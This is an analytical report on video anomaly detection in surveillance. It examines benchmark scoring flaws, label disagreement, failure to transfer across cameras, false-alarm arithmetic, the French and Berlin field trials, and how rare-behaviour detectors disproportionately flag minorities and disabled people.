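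The high scores partly reflect the kinds of anomalies in the datasets, not just good detection. Mumcu and colleagues point out that Ped1, Ped2 and Avenue contain very few location-dependent anomalies, so ignoring location barely lowers a detector's score. Most anomalies in ShanghaiTech involve unusual movement, and *Bounding-Box Trajectories Matter for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.886 there for a one-class detector that relies on how the boxes around people and objects move.

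The way researchers process the scores can also raise the reported results. Safaei and Kazemi's detector combines two measures of prediction error, and they report the AUC at the best weighting for each dataset, which put 60 per cent on one measure for Ped2 and 100 per cent on it for Avenue. A station has no marked anomalies from which to find the best weighting. They also rescale the scores within each test clip, which a live system cannot do. This rescaling is so common that *Strictly Causal Streaming Video Anomaly Detection with a Theoretically-Grounded State-Space Core* (2026) follows it as the standard protocol, even though the paper presents a detector for live video.

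### Counting a correct detection

Suppose a man climbs over the ticket barrier on the left of the picture while a ceiling light flickers on the right, and the detector flags the light but misses the man. Whether the test counts this as a success depends on its scoring criterion.

| Criterion | Correct detection | False alarm | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-level | Any flagged pixel in a frame that contains an anomaly | Any flagged pixel in a frame without one | Correct detection |
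| Pixel-level | Flagged pixels cover at least 40% of the anomaly | Any flagged pixel in a frame without an anomaly | Miss, no false alarm |
| Region-based | A flagged region overlaps the anomaly sufficiently | Each flagged region that overlaps no anomaly sufficiently | Miss and one false alarm |
| Track-based | Sufficient overlap in at least 10% of the event's frames | Same as region-based | One false alarm; the event still counts if other frames show enough overlap |

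The frame-level criterion therefore credits a detector even when it flags the wrong part of an anomalous frame. *Street Scene* gives a real example in which a person opens a car boot in the upper left of the frame and the detector flags an area nowhere near it, yet the frame counts as a correct detection with no false alarm.

The pixel-level criterion has a loophole that can make it no stricter than the frame-level one. A detector can flag every pixel of any frame in which it has flagged one. This covers any anomaly in the frame completely, and a normal frame still counts as only one false alarm, so the pixel-level score rises to equal the frame-level score. Some published pixel-level scores on Avenue are higher than the frame-level ones, which is impossible. Ramachandra and colleagues traced these scores to faulty evaluation code that several papers had used.

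The region-based and track-based criteria close the loophole by measuring intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with a threshold of 0.1. If the man at the barrier fills a box of 60 by 150 pixels, a flagged box of 200 by 300 around him scores 9,000 / 60,000 = 0.15 and passes. Flagging the whole frame of 1,280 by 720 scores 0.01 and fails. The threshold is deliberately low because shadows can enlarge a detection and annotators draw boxes imprecisely.

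The choice among these criteria can change which detector scores better. On Street Scene, an autoencoder did about as well at frame level as a simple detector that compared foreground patches with stored examples, but it located anomalies poorly and scored well below the foreground detector on the newer criteria. The two newer criteria can also rank detectors differently. At low false-alarm rates, a movement-based detector found more of the anomalous events than the foreground detector but fewer of the anomalous regions. It missed loiterers, and a loiterer who stands still for minutes adds an anomalous region in every frame.

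Few researchers use the newer criteria. Mumcu and colleagues reviewed 46 conference papers from 2024 and 2025, of which five tested whether the detector could locate an anomaly within the picture. Scores on such tests can be low. *Learning Where and When* (2026) reports a track-based score of 33.3 per cent and a region-based score of 19.2 per cent for a weakly supervised detector on ShanghaiTech, and describes this as a large improvement on earlier methods. Other weakly supervised detectors have a frame-level AUC of about 0.98 on the same dataset.

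The newer criteria also have a weakness, because the usual summary averages the detection rate over all settings from zero to one false region per frame. At Street Scene's 15 frames a second, one false region per frame is 54,000 an hour, so most of the average comes from settings that no control room could use.

### Disagreement over labels, and late detection

All these criteria treat the labels as correct, but labels can be uncertain. In an example from Ramachandra and colleagues, the training footage shows two people walking side by side, and the test footage shows two people holding hands. An annotator has to decide whether that is an anomaly, in which frame it starts, and whether the anomalous area is both people or only their hands.

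Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, measured how much annotators disagree. They had the anomalous test videos of UCF-Crime, MSAD and XD-Violence relabelled so that each had four independent sets of labels. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.51 for UCF-Crime, 0.64 for MSAD and 0.68 for XD-Violence. On UCF-Crime, annotators typically placed the start of an event within about half a second of one another but differed by about six seconds on its end, partly because some included the aftermath.

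At least 30 per cent of the videos in the stealing, shoplifting and burglary categories looked normal to the people who relabelled them. A person carrying a T-shirt out of view might be a thief or a shop assistant, and the footage alone does not show which.

These differences are large compared with the gaps between detectors. With the original labels on UCF-Crime, two weakly supervised detectors, VadCLIP and UR-DMU, had AUCs of 0.889 and 0.887. When Liu and colleagues averaged the AUC over all four sets of labels, the scores were 0.900 and 0.876, so VadCLIP's lead grew from 0.002 to 0.024.

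Frame-level AUC also doesn't depend on when the detector reacts during an event. Suppose a fight on the concourse lasts 60 seconds and the detector gives high scores for 20 of them. The AUC is the same whether those are the first 20 seconds, when staff could still step in, or the last 20. When Liu and colleagues reordered VadCLIP's scores within each anomalous stretch, the AUC stayed at 0.900 whether the highest scores came first or last.

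They proposed a measure that gives each detection a credit according to its position in the event:

s(Δ) = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−7(2Δ − 1)))

Here Δ is 0 at the start of the event and 1 at the end. A detection a quarter of the way through gets 0.97, one halfway through gets 0.5, and one three-quarters of the way through gets 0.03. On the shuffled scores, the resulting measure was 0.783 with the highest scores first and 0.675 with the highest last. Because Δ is a fraction of the event, a detector that takes two and a half minutes to detect a ten-minute assault also gets 0.97, so a station would probably prefer a measure based on the delay in seconds.

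### Frames from different videos

A frame-level AUC compares each anomalous frame with normal frames from the whole test set, most of which come from other videos. In a control room, the detector has to pick out the unusual moment in one camera's stream. If most robberies in a test set happen at petrol stations, a detector that gives every petrol-station frame 0.9 and every other frame 0.1 will get a good AUC, even though its score doesn't change when a robbery starts.

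Song and Lee show how to separate the two kinds of comparison. If video i has aᵢ anomalous and nᵢ normal frames, and the whole test set has A and N, then

AUC = w · AUC_within + (1 − w) · AUC_across, with w = Σᵢ aᵢnᵢ / (A · N)

AUC_within uses only pairs of frames from the same video, and AUC_across uses only pairs from different videos. The weight w is the share of all pairs of anomalous and normal frames that come from the same video. For ten videos with 100 anomalous and 900 normal frames each, w is 10 × 90,000 / (1,000 × 9,000), or 10 per cent. With a hundred such videos it is 1 per cent. On UCF-Crime it is 0.39 per cent, so a detector that went from random to perfect ranking of frames within each video would gain less than 0.002 in overall AUC.

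Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, examined how pooling frames across videos affects detector rankings on UCF-Crime. Their results concern only weakly supervised detectors. One detector, DSANet, had an AUC of 0.894 over the pooled frames but averaged 0.698 within individual videos. Several detectors with lower pooled scores were better at finding when an anomaly occurred within a video.

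The audit also tested whether the published differences between detectors are larger than chance variation. Abdulaziz and Bondarev resampled the test videos 1,000 times with replacement and compared pairs of detectors on each sample. Among six detectors that used the same video features, pooled AUC could not reliably separate any of the 15 pairs, while the within-video measure separated five. Researchers often announce a new best result based on an AUC gain of 0.004 or 0.005. In this test, no pair that close was distinguishable within any group of detectors that used the same features.

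When Abdulaziz and Bondarev looked only at normal footage, every detector's scores varied with the video's resolution and colour encoding, which have nothing to do with crime. They found that most of these biases, though not the one from colour encoding, affect normal and anomalous frames alike and so largely cancel out in the AUC.

One-class detectors do better under this analysis, even though only 0.8 per cent of the pairs in ShanghaiTech's one-class test come from the same video. Song and Lee replaced every frame's score with the average for its video, which removes all information about timing. In 120 runs of weakly supervised detectors, the median run kept 98.8 per cent of its margin above chance. The best one-class detector they tested on ShanghaiTech fell from an AUC of 0.893 to 0.613. Its AUC within videos was 0.922, so it was separating normal from anomalous moments. Part of the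 difference between the two kinds of detector comes from the test videos. Even a perfect ranking of whole videos would give only 0.758 on the one-class test, compared with 0.984 on the version of ShanghaiTech that weakly supervised researchers use.

### Moving to another camera

The one-class scores so far come from detectors tested in the same places where they were trained. Rashidi used a deliberately simple detector to test what happens when the place changes. It embeds whole frames with a pretrained network, and a frame's anomaly score is one minus its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the normal training footage. It does not measure movement or location within the frame.

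Rashidi trained this detector separately on Ped1, Ped2, Avenue and ShanghaiTech and tested each version on all four. Repeating this with four pretrained networks gave 64 tests, 16 on the same dataset and 48 on a different one.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean frame-level AUC | 0.704 | 0.499 |
| Mean equal-error rate | 34.9% | 50.2% |
| False alarms per hour when catching 90% of anomalous frames | 26,406 | 32,456 |

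On a new dataset the detector did no better than guessing. DINOv2 had the highest average AUC of the four networks on familiar footage and the lowest on unfamiliar footage, and Rashidi concludes that better features make the problem worse. The evidence for this is weak, since the four averages on unfamiliar footage all lie between 0.490 and 0.511. Changing the scoring rule from nearest neighbours to a Mahalanobis distance did not help either, and the AUC on three of the datasets fell from 0.704 to 0.497.

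Across all 64 tests, the median was 31,931 false alarms an hour, counted as single frames rather than separate events. At the ten frames a second that Rashidi assumes, an hour has 36,000 frames, so the detector was flagging 89 per cent of normal frames. A detector that flagged frames at random would have to flag 90 per cent of them, or 32,400 an hour, to catch 90 per cent of the anomalous ones. The figure for different datasets is therefore about what random guessing would produce.

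Rashidi translates the median into about nine alarms a second, but software can merge neighbouring flagged frames into one alert. A harmless person standing in an odd spot for a minute would account for 600 frames but could trigger a single alert. Even so, with 89 per cent of frames flagged, the alert would stay on nearly all the time. The requirement to catch 90 per cent of anomalous frames is also stricter than a control room needs, because one timely alert per incident is enough. A more realistic setting would give far fewer false alarms on familiar footage, though Rashidi does not report how many.

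The detector's simplicity also limits the result. Even on familiar footage it scored only 0.60 to 0.63 on Avenue, where better one-class detectors reach 0.90, and the audit included no detectors that predict frames or follow bodies. The ShanghaiTech test used 71,030 frames instead of the usual 42,883, and Rashidi acknowledges using a redistributed copy of the dataset, which may shift the scores.

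Detectors based on body pose transfer to other datasets to some extent. In *STEP* (2026), a detector trained on ShanghaiTech scored 0.863 there and 0.824 on UBnormal, a collection of computer-animated scenes. One trained on UBnormal scored 0.772 on ShanghaiTech. In *VQ-VAD* (2026), a pose detector trained on a separate collection of human movement scored 0.751 on ShanghaiTech, compared with 0.806 when trained on ShanghaiTech itself. On HuVAD, a harder dataset, it scored 0.574, compared with 0.653 when trained on HuVAD. Skeletons leave out the background, which probably made up most of what Rashidi's whole-frame embeddings recorded.

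Weakly supervised detectors can also fail by learning to associate anomalies with particular places. Liu and colleagues rearranged ShanghaiTech so that, during training, some places appeared only in normal videos and others only in anomalous ones. The detector's AUC was 0.946 on new places but fell to 0.164, far below chance, on the training places with the roles reversed. A one-class detector trained on one fixed camera can't learn this association, because every frame shows the same place.

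### General knowledge on a particular street

Training-free detectors avoid the problem of moving between cameras by not learning from any of them. Mumcu and colleagues tested how well this works on Street Scene, using frame-level AUC:

| Detector | Type | UCF-Crime | Street Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | Training-free | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | Training-free | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LAVAD | Training-free | 0.80 | 0.56 |
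| VERA | Weakly supervised | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Yang and Radke's region models | One-class | Not tested | 0.67 |
| MLLM-EVAD | One-class | Not tested | 0.67 |

The training-free detectors recognise burglary and fighting but cannot identify where parking is legal on this street, which the one-class detectors learned from the street's own footage.

VERA's score of 0.00 on Street Scene is mostly a result of how the curve was drawn. VERA labels each frame either normal or anomalous, and it labelled every Street Scene frame normal. Mumcu and colleagues drew the curve so that it detected nothing until the false-alarm rate reached 100 per cent, which leaves no area underneath. Under the convention that Song and Lee use, a tie counts as half a correct comparison, so a detector that gives every frame the same score gets 0.5. VERA was useless on this footage but no worse than guessing. It failed even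 though its training had included all the anomalous videos in the Street Scene test.

The comparison has limits. Jones, one of the paper's authors, helped create Street Scene, and Jones and Mumcu worked on MLLM-EVAD. The team ran the training-free detectors and VERA on Street Scene themselves and took the other scores from publications. They present the results to illustrate a structural weakness, not to rank the methods. A score of 0.67 is also modest, because a normal frame gets a higher anomaly score than an anomalous one in about a third of comparisons.

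### Defect or design

Rashidi regards a detector's failure to transfer to new cameras as a defect. A surveillance network contains cameras that the detector has never seen, so a score from the camera it was trained on answers "a question a deployment never asks". Mumcu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that normal behaviour is specific to a place, so a detector can learn it only by watching that place. On that view, failure on another camera is to be expected.

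The second view fits one-class detection better. A station that buys such a system expects to spend some weeks recording from each camera, as BRS Labs told its customers to do. Rashidi's 0.499 is therefore closer to a measure of what happens if someone skips those weeks, copies a model from one camera to another, or replaces the view with a very different one. It doesn't estimate how well the system would work after the recording period. Scores on familiar footage are more relevant, and those for Street Scene are already low.

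Benchmarks leave out the work that local training requires. A city with a thousand cameras needs a thousand normality models, and somebody has to keep them all up to date. Mumcu and colleagues accept that a general detector, which needs no retraining, may be good enough where people mainly want to find fights, burglaries and falls. The partial success of pose detectors also suggests that some of the performance Rashidi's detector lost was avoidable, since a fall looks much the same on any concourse.

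The two sides disagree less about the remedy. Rashidi proposes adjusting the normality model with a short clip from the new camera, a small version of the local training that Mumcu and colleagues want. Researchers could test how much footage is enough by giving a detector an hour, a day and then a week from an unfamiliar camera and recording how its score changes. They would also need footage from other seasons and from after dark, which Street Scene lacks because it was filmed on summer days.

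## How scores become alerts, and what field trials found

A detector can do well on a benchmark and still be unusable in a control room, because real incidents are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that software cuts one camera's footage into ten-second windows, 8,640 a day, and that one of them shows a real anomaly. The detector catches 90 per cent of anomalies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal windows. On an average day it raises 0.9 correct alerts and 8,639 × 0.01 ≈ 86 false alarms, so the precision is 0.9 / 87.3, or about 1 per cent. In general,

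precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

With 500 such cameras, the control room would get about 43,000 false alarms a day, one every two seconds, and 450 correct alerts. Watching ten seconds of video for each alert would take about 120 hours, or fifteen eight-hour shifts without a break.

Catching every anomaly would raise precision to only 1.1 per cent. For half the alerts to be right, false alarms would have to fall to 0.9 per camera a day across 8,639 normal windows. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent, or one normal window in 9,600. If the anomaly happened once a month instead of once a day, only about 3 per cent of this stricter detector's alerts would be right. Making half of them right would then require a rate of one normal window in 288,000.

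### Thresholds and grouping

In principle, a station could set the threshold by weighing the two kinds of error against each other. If a needless check costs c and a missed incident costs m, an alert is worth raising whenever

p · m > (1 − p) · c

where p is the probability that the window shows a real incident. If missing an incident is as bad as 1,000 needless checks, staff should look at anything with a probability above about 0.1 per cent. But the score of a one-class detector measures distance from normal footage, and a station has too few incidents on record to convert that distance into a probability.

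Fixing the false-alarm rate first, as Koizumi and colleagues did for sound, and basing it on the operators' workload is more practical. If operators can check 200 clips a day from 500 cameras that together produce 4.32 million windows a day, one window in 21,600 can trigger an alert. A month of footage from one camera would contain only about a dozen such windows, so a threshold estimated from it would be rough. Pooling footage from all the cameras gives a more reliable estimate, but the busiest cameras then produce most of the 200 alerts.

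A strict threshold can also hide how well a system works. In France's 2023–2025 trial of known-event detectors, the Paris transport operator RATP set the speed threshold for "crowd movement" so high that the software raised no alert of that type during the Olympics. For crowd density, operators often required more than ten people at over five per square metre, and the software detected no such crowd at the Cannes film festival. Both examples come from the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The strict settings kept interruptions low but left no evidence about whether the software would recognise a dangerous crowd.

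Merging neighbouring flagged windows into a single alert also reduces the number of false alarms. If these come in runs of six windows on average, the 86 a day become about 14.

Another method is to raise an alert only after two flagged windows in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, almost exactly the rate needed above. But a shadow or puddle that causes one false alarm will usually cause another ten seconds later, so the real gain is smaller. The rule also delays every alert and misses incidents that last only one window.

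RATP's supplier set a minimum delay between two alerts of the same type from the same zone of the same camera. On the crowded network, RATP shortened this to 30 seconds to avoid missing anything important. The Comité d'évaluation noted that a long delay can hide a new event that follows an old one, while a short delay fills the screen with repeat alerts, for instance when a maintenance crew spends an hour in a forbidden zone. Operators wanted a button to pause one camera in such cases, but the software had none.

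### When normal changes

A threshold that suits one month may not suit the next. If normal scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, 1 per cent of normal windows exceed it. If the average then rises by one standard deviation, 9 per cent exceed it, and the camera's 86 false alarms a day become about 790.

Engineers call such a change drift. A normality model built in June has no examples of umbrellas, winter coats or darkness at half past four. Hoardings around building works send people along new routes, and the scene changes again when they come down. If the city opens a bus stop outside the station, a queue forms where nobody used to stand, and the detector will flag it until somebody retrains the model.

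The simplest remedy is to retrain regularly on the most recent weeks. With a short training period, the detector adapts quickly to the bus stop, but it may flag things that are normal only occasionally, such as a Christmas market. Within a few weeks it also starts to treat new trouble, such as daily barrier-jumping, as normal. With a long training period, it recognises more of these occasional events but keeps flagging the queue for longer. Either way, retraining can change which incidents the detector catches, and staff will notice only if they test it again, for example by replaying recordings of staged incidents.

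Changing scenes also affected the French detectors, even though they did not learn from the sites they watched. Technicians had calibrated many cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics disrupted detection so badly that staff temporarily switched some cameras off. At the Gare du Nord, puddles and the furniture added for the Games caused false alerts about abandoned objects. Staff also had to recalibrate any camera that a knock or a repair had moved. Mounting cameras higher protects them from knocks but makes people smaller in the picture, which worsens detection.

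### France's trial, by event and operator

A law of May 2023 allowed the trial at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. Every detector looked for situations on the government's list of eight: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, entry into a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive density and fire. The interior ministry also ruled out software that keeps learning from the footage it analyses in use. The trial therefore didn't test any one-class detectors, and its error rates can't be applied to them.

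Four operators took part: the Paris police, RATP, the national railway SNCF and the city of Cannes. The first three used software from Wintics, and Cannes used software from Videtics. According to *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a report for the French Senate, the operators ran the software 47 times, at about 30 events and on some 800 cameras, for about €0.9 million in all.

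The table combines the counts from the two reports. A false alert here is one in which the software was wrong about what was in the footage.

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden zone | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| SNCF, all events | Forbidden zone | 893 | 233 | 26% |
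| | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| | Crowd density | 28 | 0 | 0% |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The operators supplied these counts themselves, each using its own criteria, so the counts are only roughly comparable. Results still differed clearly by type of event. The software did well when the task was mostly geometry, such as checking whether a person was inside a drawn zone. Perspective caused many of the remaining errors. In a flat image, the head and shoulders of someone standing on a platform can appear to be over the track. At a site beside the Marne, moving branches, animals and insects set off alerts.

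Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. The software has to detect a bag and determine that its owner has gone, although it can't recognise individuals. If a stranger stops beside the bag, the software may treat the stranger as the owner. It also mistook benches, signs, bins, cleaning machines and sometimes people sitting still for luggage. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 abandoned-object alerts, of which 168 were false. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 concerned cleaning equipment, leaving 21 that merited an operator's attention.

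Fire and fall detection performed worst. The fire detectors reacted to car headlights, illuminated signs and the reflection of sunrise and sunset in fountains. The Paris police abandoned fall detection during set-up because the software confused a person with any object of similar size, and in Cannes it mistook the pavement for someone lying down. Neither operator recorded a correct alert about a fall.

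Cannes had the heaviest alert load. During the film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, about 170 per camera a day. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone out. Results improved at later events, after the city chose cameras mounted lower, raised the alert threshold and worked more closely with the supplier. At the Christmas market, the software detected soldiers' rifles it had previously missed. It also detected a blunt sword won at a fairground stall, which led to the city's only check on the ground.

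### Correct alerts that nobody needed

A correct alert may still need no response. The Comité d'évaluation distinguished software errors from "operational" false positives, in which the software works as intended but the event doesn't matter, as when an authorised worker walks along the track. SNCF's operators judged 357 of the 1,012 alerts they handled (35 per cent) to be relevant. The share was 57 per cent for forbidden zones and 10 per cent for abandoned objects.

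RATP used a stricter test, counting the alerts that staff passed on to its security control room. During the Olympics, 14 of its 1,569 correct alerts met it. RATP ran up to 300 feeds for 20 days, or about 6,000 camera-days, which works out to roughly one such alert per camera every 430 days. The worked example above was therefore generous in assuming a real anomaly every day. If there were one incident every 430 days and the detector caught 90 per cent of incidents, it could flag no more than about one normal window in four million for half its alerts to be right.

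RATP's 516 false alerts nevertheless come to only 0.09 per camera a day, about a thousandth of the 86 in the worked example. A detector can reach such a rate if it looks only for a few listed events, in zones technicians have drawn by hand, with thresholds set to limit alerts, but a one-class detector has no list of events to narrow its search.

Nobody knows how many incidents the French software missed, because counting them would have meant watching all the footage or staging incidents. SNCF designed a measure of missed events but had no time to use it. The company investigated the overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and found that no camera set up to detect crowd density had the crowd in view. The Paris police made one small check, at the committee's request, and found that the two patrols the software had detected in a forbidden zone one day were the only ones there that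 day.

Few alerts led to action. The committee counted one intervention by the Paris police that would not have happened without the software, and seven by SNCF. RATP passed 62 cases to its control room over the whole trial, and a few led to interventions. These numbers probably understate the software's value in ordinary times, because the Olympics put an average of 30,000 police and gendarmes a day on duty in the Paris region, and they would have seen most incidents themselves. The police found the software most useful on an uninhabited island near the rowing venue, where no patrols were stationed.

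The committee called the operational benefit limited but real. The four operators were more enthusiastic, and all wanted to keep the software or at least extend the trial. At SNCF, five of the six video operators surveyed wanted to continue. Their support carries some weight because they worked with the alerts every day, but they could not judge what the software missed. Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial with a wider choice of software.

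### What operators can and cannot correct

Supporters of these systems stress that a person checks every alert. The check works well against some errors. An operator can see at once that a "fire" is a shop sign, and RATP's staff looked at neighbouring cameras to see whether a bag's owner was just outside the picture.

The check also depends on the number of alerts. If 1 per cent of alerts are real, an operator who dismisses every one without looking is right 99 per cent of the time. Frequent false alerts can therefore make operators less attentive, which psychologists call alert fatigue. In Cannes, a single officer per shift received an alert every 30 seconds on average, and nearly a third of the alerts went unhandled. Some officers there and in the Paris police became discouraged during the first tests, but their views improved as the settings did. An SNCF operator said the false alerts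 did not bother him because he could always see what had caused them.

*Comparaison européenne et internationale sur les traitements algorithmiques en matière de vidéoprotection*, an annex to the French evaluation, gathers reports from other countries, including a Belgian account of Brussels police overwhelmed by alarms and press reports of efficiency gains. Willesden Green station in London tested a known-event system for a year from October 2022, and on several occasions a passenger just raising an arm set off an aggression alert.

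Operators can also trust the software too much, which is called automation bias. Someone who receives an alert about aggression may interpret an ambiguous gesture as the start of a fight. SNCF accepted that the software did not mark the cause of an alert on the screen, because staff would then examine the picture for themselves. RATP would have preferred the marking, since finding the cause in a crowded image takes time. In the French trial, staff instead set aside nearly all the correct alerts, but the alerts mostly concerned people in the wrong place and unattended objects, where the facts are easy to check.

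An operator who only reviews alerts cannot find incidents the software missed, and may dismiss some that it caught. If the software catches 90 per cent of incidents and the operator recognises 80 per cent of those, together they catch 72 per cent. Operators who also watch live feeds may find some of the missed incidents, which is why the Cannes police insisted that officers keep looking for trouble on their own initiative.

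Teaching a one-class model to ignore whatever operators dismiss has a similar limit, because it supplies no examples of missed incidents. If a tired operator dismisses a real assault, the model will also learn to ignore similar assaults.

An alert is also useless if nobody can respond. SNCF did not use the software in stations where staff could not reach an incident in time. RATP, which had teams nearby, reported that it halved its response time once an alert came in.

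### Products that learn normal activity

Commercial one-class products have been on sale for more than a decade. Transit agencies in San Francisco and Atlanta bought one of them, AISight. Avigilon, a camera maker owned by Motorola Solutions, sells a feature called Unusual Motion Detection, which learns the typical movement in a scene without rules from the user and flags departures from it in live and recorded video. The Australian company iCetana sells software that learns each camera's usual activity and shows guards the feeds with unusual activity.

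There appears to be no published independent test of any of the three that counts alerts and errors as the French evaluation did.

How a product uses its scores may matter as much as its accuracy. A video wall could rank its feeds, as the VANAHEIM metro project ranked its microphones, and always show the 12 highest-scoring of 500. Guards would then have the same amount to watch however many false alarms the detector would otherwise have raised. But a camera whose scene has drifted can stay on the wall for days.

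Searching recordings is also easier than raising live alerts. If police know the hour in which a theft took place, they have 360 windows to search, one of which shows it. A detector with the same error rates as the worked example flags about 3.6 normal windows and finds the theft 90 per cent of the time, so its precision rises from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. This assumes that the theft looks unusual, and many do not.

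### Kottbusser Tor

In 2026, Berlin began its own trial at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in Kreuzberg. The city's interior department, the Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, set out the plan in May in its *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025* (2026). After a change to the police law in December 2025, the department wanted to test automated recognition of behaviour patterns at four places with high crime, starting with Kottbusser Tor and then the Warschauer Brücke. A separate project will cover three public buildings, including the Jewish Museum. The department estimated that the four-site project would need about €2.5 million in investment and €2.1 million in running costs up to 2030. It planned no extra police officers to handle the alerts, but expected to need nine more IT staff.

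Five companies bid for the contract, which went to adesso, with software from the firm Staige. The city government gave these details in its reply to *KI-Videoüberwachung an kriminalitätsbelasteten Orten (kbO) und an Liegenschaften*, written questions from Franco (2026), a Green member of the city parliament. In the reply, dated 6 September, it put the investment at Kottbusser Tor alone at €1.888 million and said round-the-clock trial operation had not yet begun. About 30 cameras ran in intermittent tests from 6 October. Schwarzbeck (2026) reported in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* that continuous monitoring started later that month.

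*Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) describes how an alert reaches the police. The software reduces each person to a stick figure and compares its posture and movement with the training data. It also considers the whole picture. If it finds a situation that is probably relevant to the police, a monitor in the control room switches on and an officer decides what to do. Schwarzbeck expects automation bias to push officers towards sending a patrol. The officer does not have to see an offence first, because the square is a weapons-ban zone where police may check people without suspicion.

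This description fits a known-event detector, since the software does not learn what is normal on the square, but it is hard to be certain because Berlin has no list of the behaviours the software looks for. Mannheim, where police have used similar technology since 2018, has 15 categories. They include hitting, kicking and strangling, as well as harmless activities such as dancing and hugging, which the software has to tell apart from violence. A headline from heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin*, about the plans for several sites, mentions alerts for "loitering without reason", which would be a much vaguer target than a kick. In a committee session recorded by the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city parliament, a speaker complained that the tenders had revealed some of the plans but neither parliament nor the public had received a full account.

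Berlin's interior senator, Iris Spranger, wants the cameras to help the police deploy officers in a more targeted way, ntv's *Senatorin* (2026) reported. Their usefulness for this depends largely on the number of alerts. Thirty cameras would produce about 2,600 false alarms a day at the rate in the worked example, and about three at RATP's rate. The task in Berlin is harder than RATP's because the software has to classify what people are doing as well as detect where they are.

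The three parties exploring a coalition after the city's election have agreed to evaluate the video surveillance in 2028, with the police taking part. To learn how much the software misses, the police would have to stage fights in front of the cameras or compare its alerts with assaults that victims and patrols report. The operators in the French trial did almost none of this.

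## Who is flagged when rare behaviour is treated as suspicious

The alert rates in the previous section are averages over everyone who passes a camera, and some people trigger far more alerts than average. This can happen without any rule about a minority, because a one-class detector learns from whoever appears in the training recordings. People who move, dress, gather or sound unlike the majority therefore tend to lie further from the normality model. On the concourse, they might include a man with a walking frame, a group praying together, or a family speaking a language that is rare in the recordings.

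### One threshold, two false-alarm rates

Part of the cause is that many detectors are trained to minimise the average error over all training windows. If a minority supplies 5 per cent of the windows, the majority's windows together count 19 times as much in that average. A change that lowers the majority's error by 0.1 and raises the minority's by 1.8 still lowers the average.

Suppose the anomaly scores of harmless passengers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, but the minority's average is one standard deviation higher. The station sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1 per cent of all passengers. That threshold is 2.47 standard deviations above the majority's average but only 1.47 above the minority's.

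| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers a day | 9,500 | 500 |
| Share flagged | 0.68% | 7.1% |
| False alarms a day | 64 | 35 |

The minority makes up 5 per cent of passengers but receives more than a third of the false alarms. The station's overall false-alarm rate is still 1 per cent, so the gap stays hidden unless somebody calculates the rate for each group.

The minority can be flagged more often even if its average score is no higher. If both groups have the same average but the minority's scores vary twice as much, keeping the same overall rate means flagging 10 per cent of the minority and 0.5 per cent of the majority. The minority's scores could vary more if the tracking or pose software makes larger errors on people who use walking frames.

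Who is flagged also depends on the algorithm. A group that appears in 0.5 per cent of the training windows can fall entirely outside the boundary of a one-class support vector machine with ν at 1 per cent, as the choir did, while a nearest-neighbour detector may accept wheelchair users after storing a single example.

Some people also spend much longer on camera. Suppose every passenger has a 1 in 9,600 chance of causing a false alarm in every ten seconds on camera. A commuter who spends five minutes a day in the station would cause one about every 320 days on average. A homeless person who shelters there for eight hours a day would cause one about every three days.

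The difference grows if staff act only on repeated flags. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that screen people by counting matches, which are not one-class detectors. It proves that groups with different exposure to surveillance get different false-alert rates under any common threshold. If one passenger averages one false flag a month and another averages two, their chances of reaching five in a month are 0.4 and 5.3 per cent, a roughly fourteenfold difference. The paper concludes that only equal exposure can remove such a gap.

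### Wheelchair users as anomalies

The UCSD pedestrian datasets count people in wheelchairs as anomalies. According to Ramachandra and colleagues, all "non-pedestrian objects" count as anomalous, so a wheelchair user on a walkway is in the same category as a cart. The examples of anomalous events on the web page of *ADOC*, a dataset of 24 hours of video from a university campus, include a mobility scooter, a person carrying an umbrella and people having a conversation.

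A one-class detector never trains on these labels, but they influence which detectors researchers prefer. Suppose that 5 per cent of the anomalous frames in a test show wheelchair users. A detector that ranks every other anomalous frame above every normal one, but scores wheelchair users like any other pedestrian, gets a frame-level AUC of 0.975. A detector that also flags the wheelchair users gets 1. Researchers often announce a new best result for a gain about a fifth the size of that 0.025 difference. Relabelling those frames as normal would instead favour the detector that does not flag wheelchair users.

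The label fits the datasets' purpose, which is to test whether a detector notices things absent from the training footage. It becomes harmful when someone cites the resulting score as evidence that a product can recognise suspicious behaviour.

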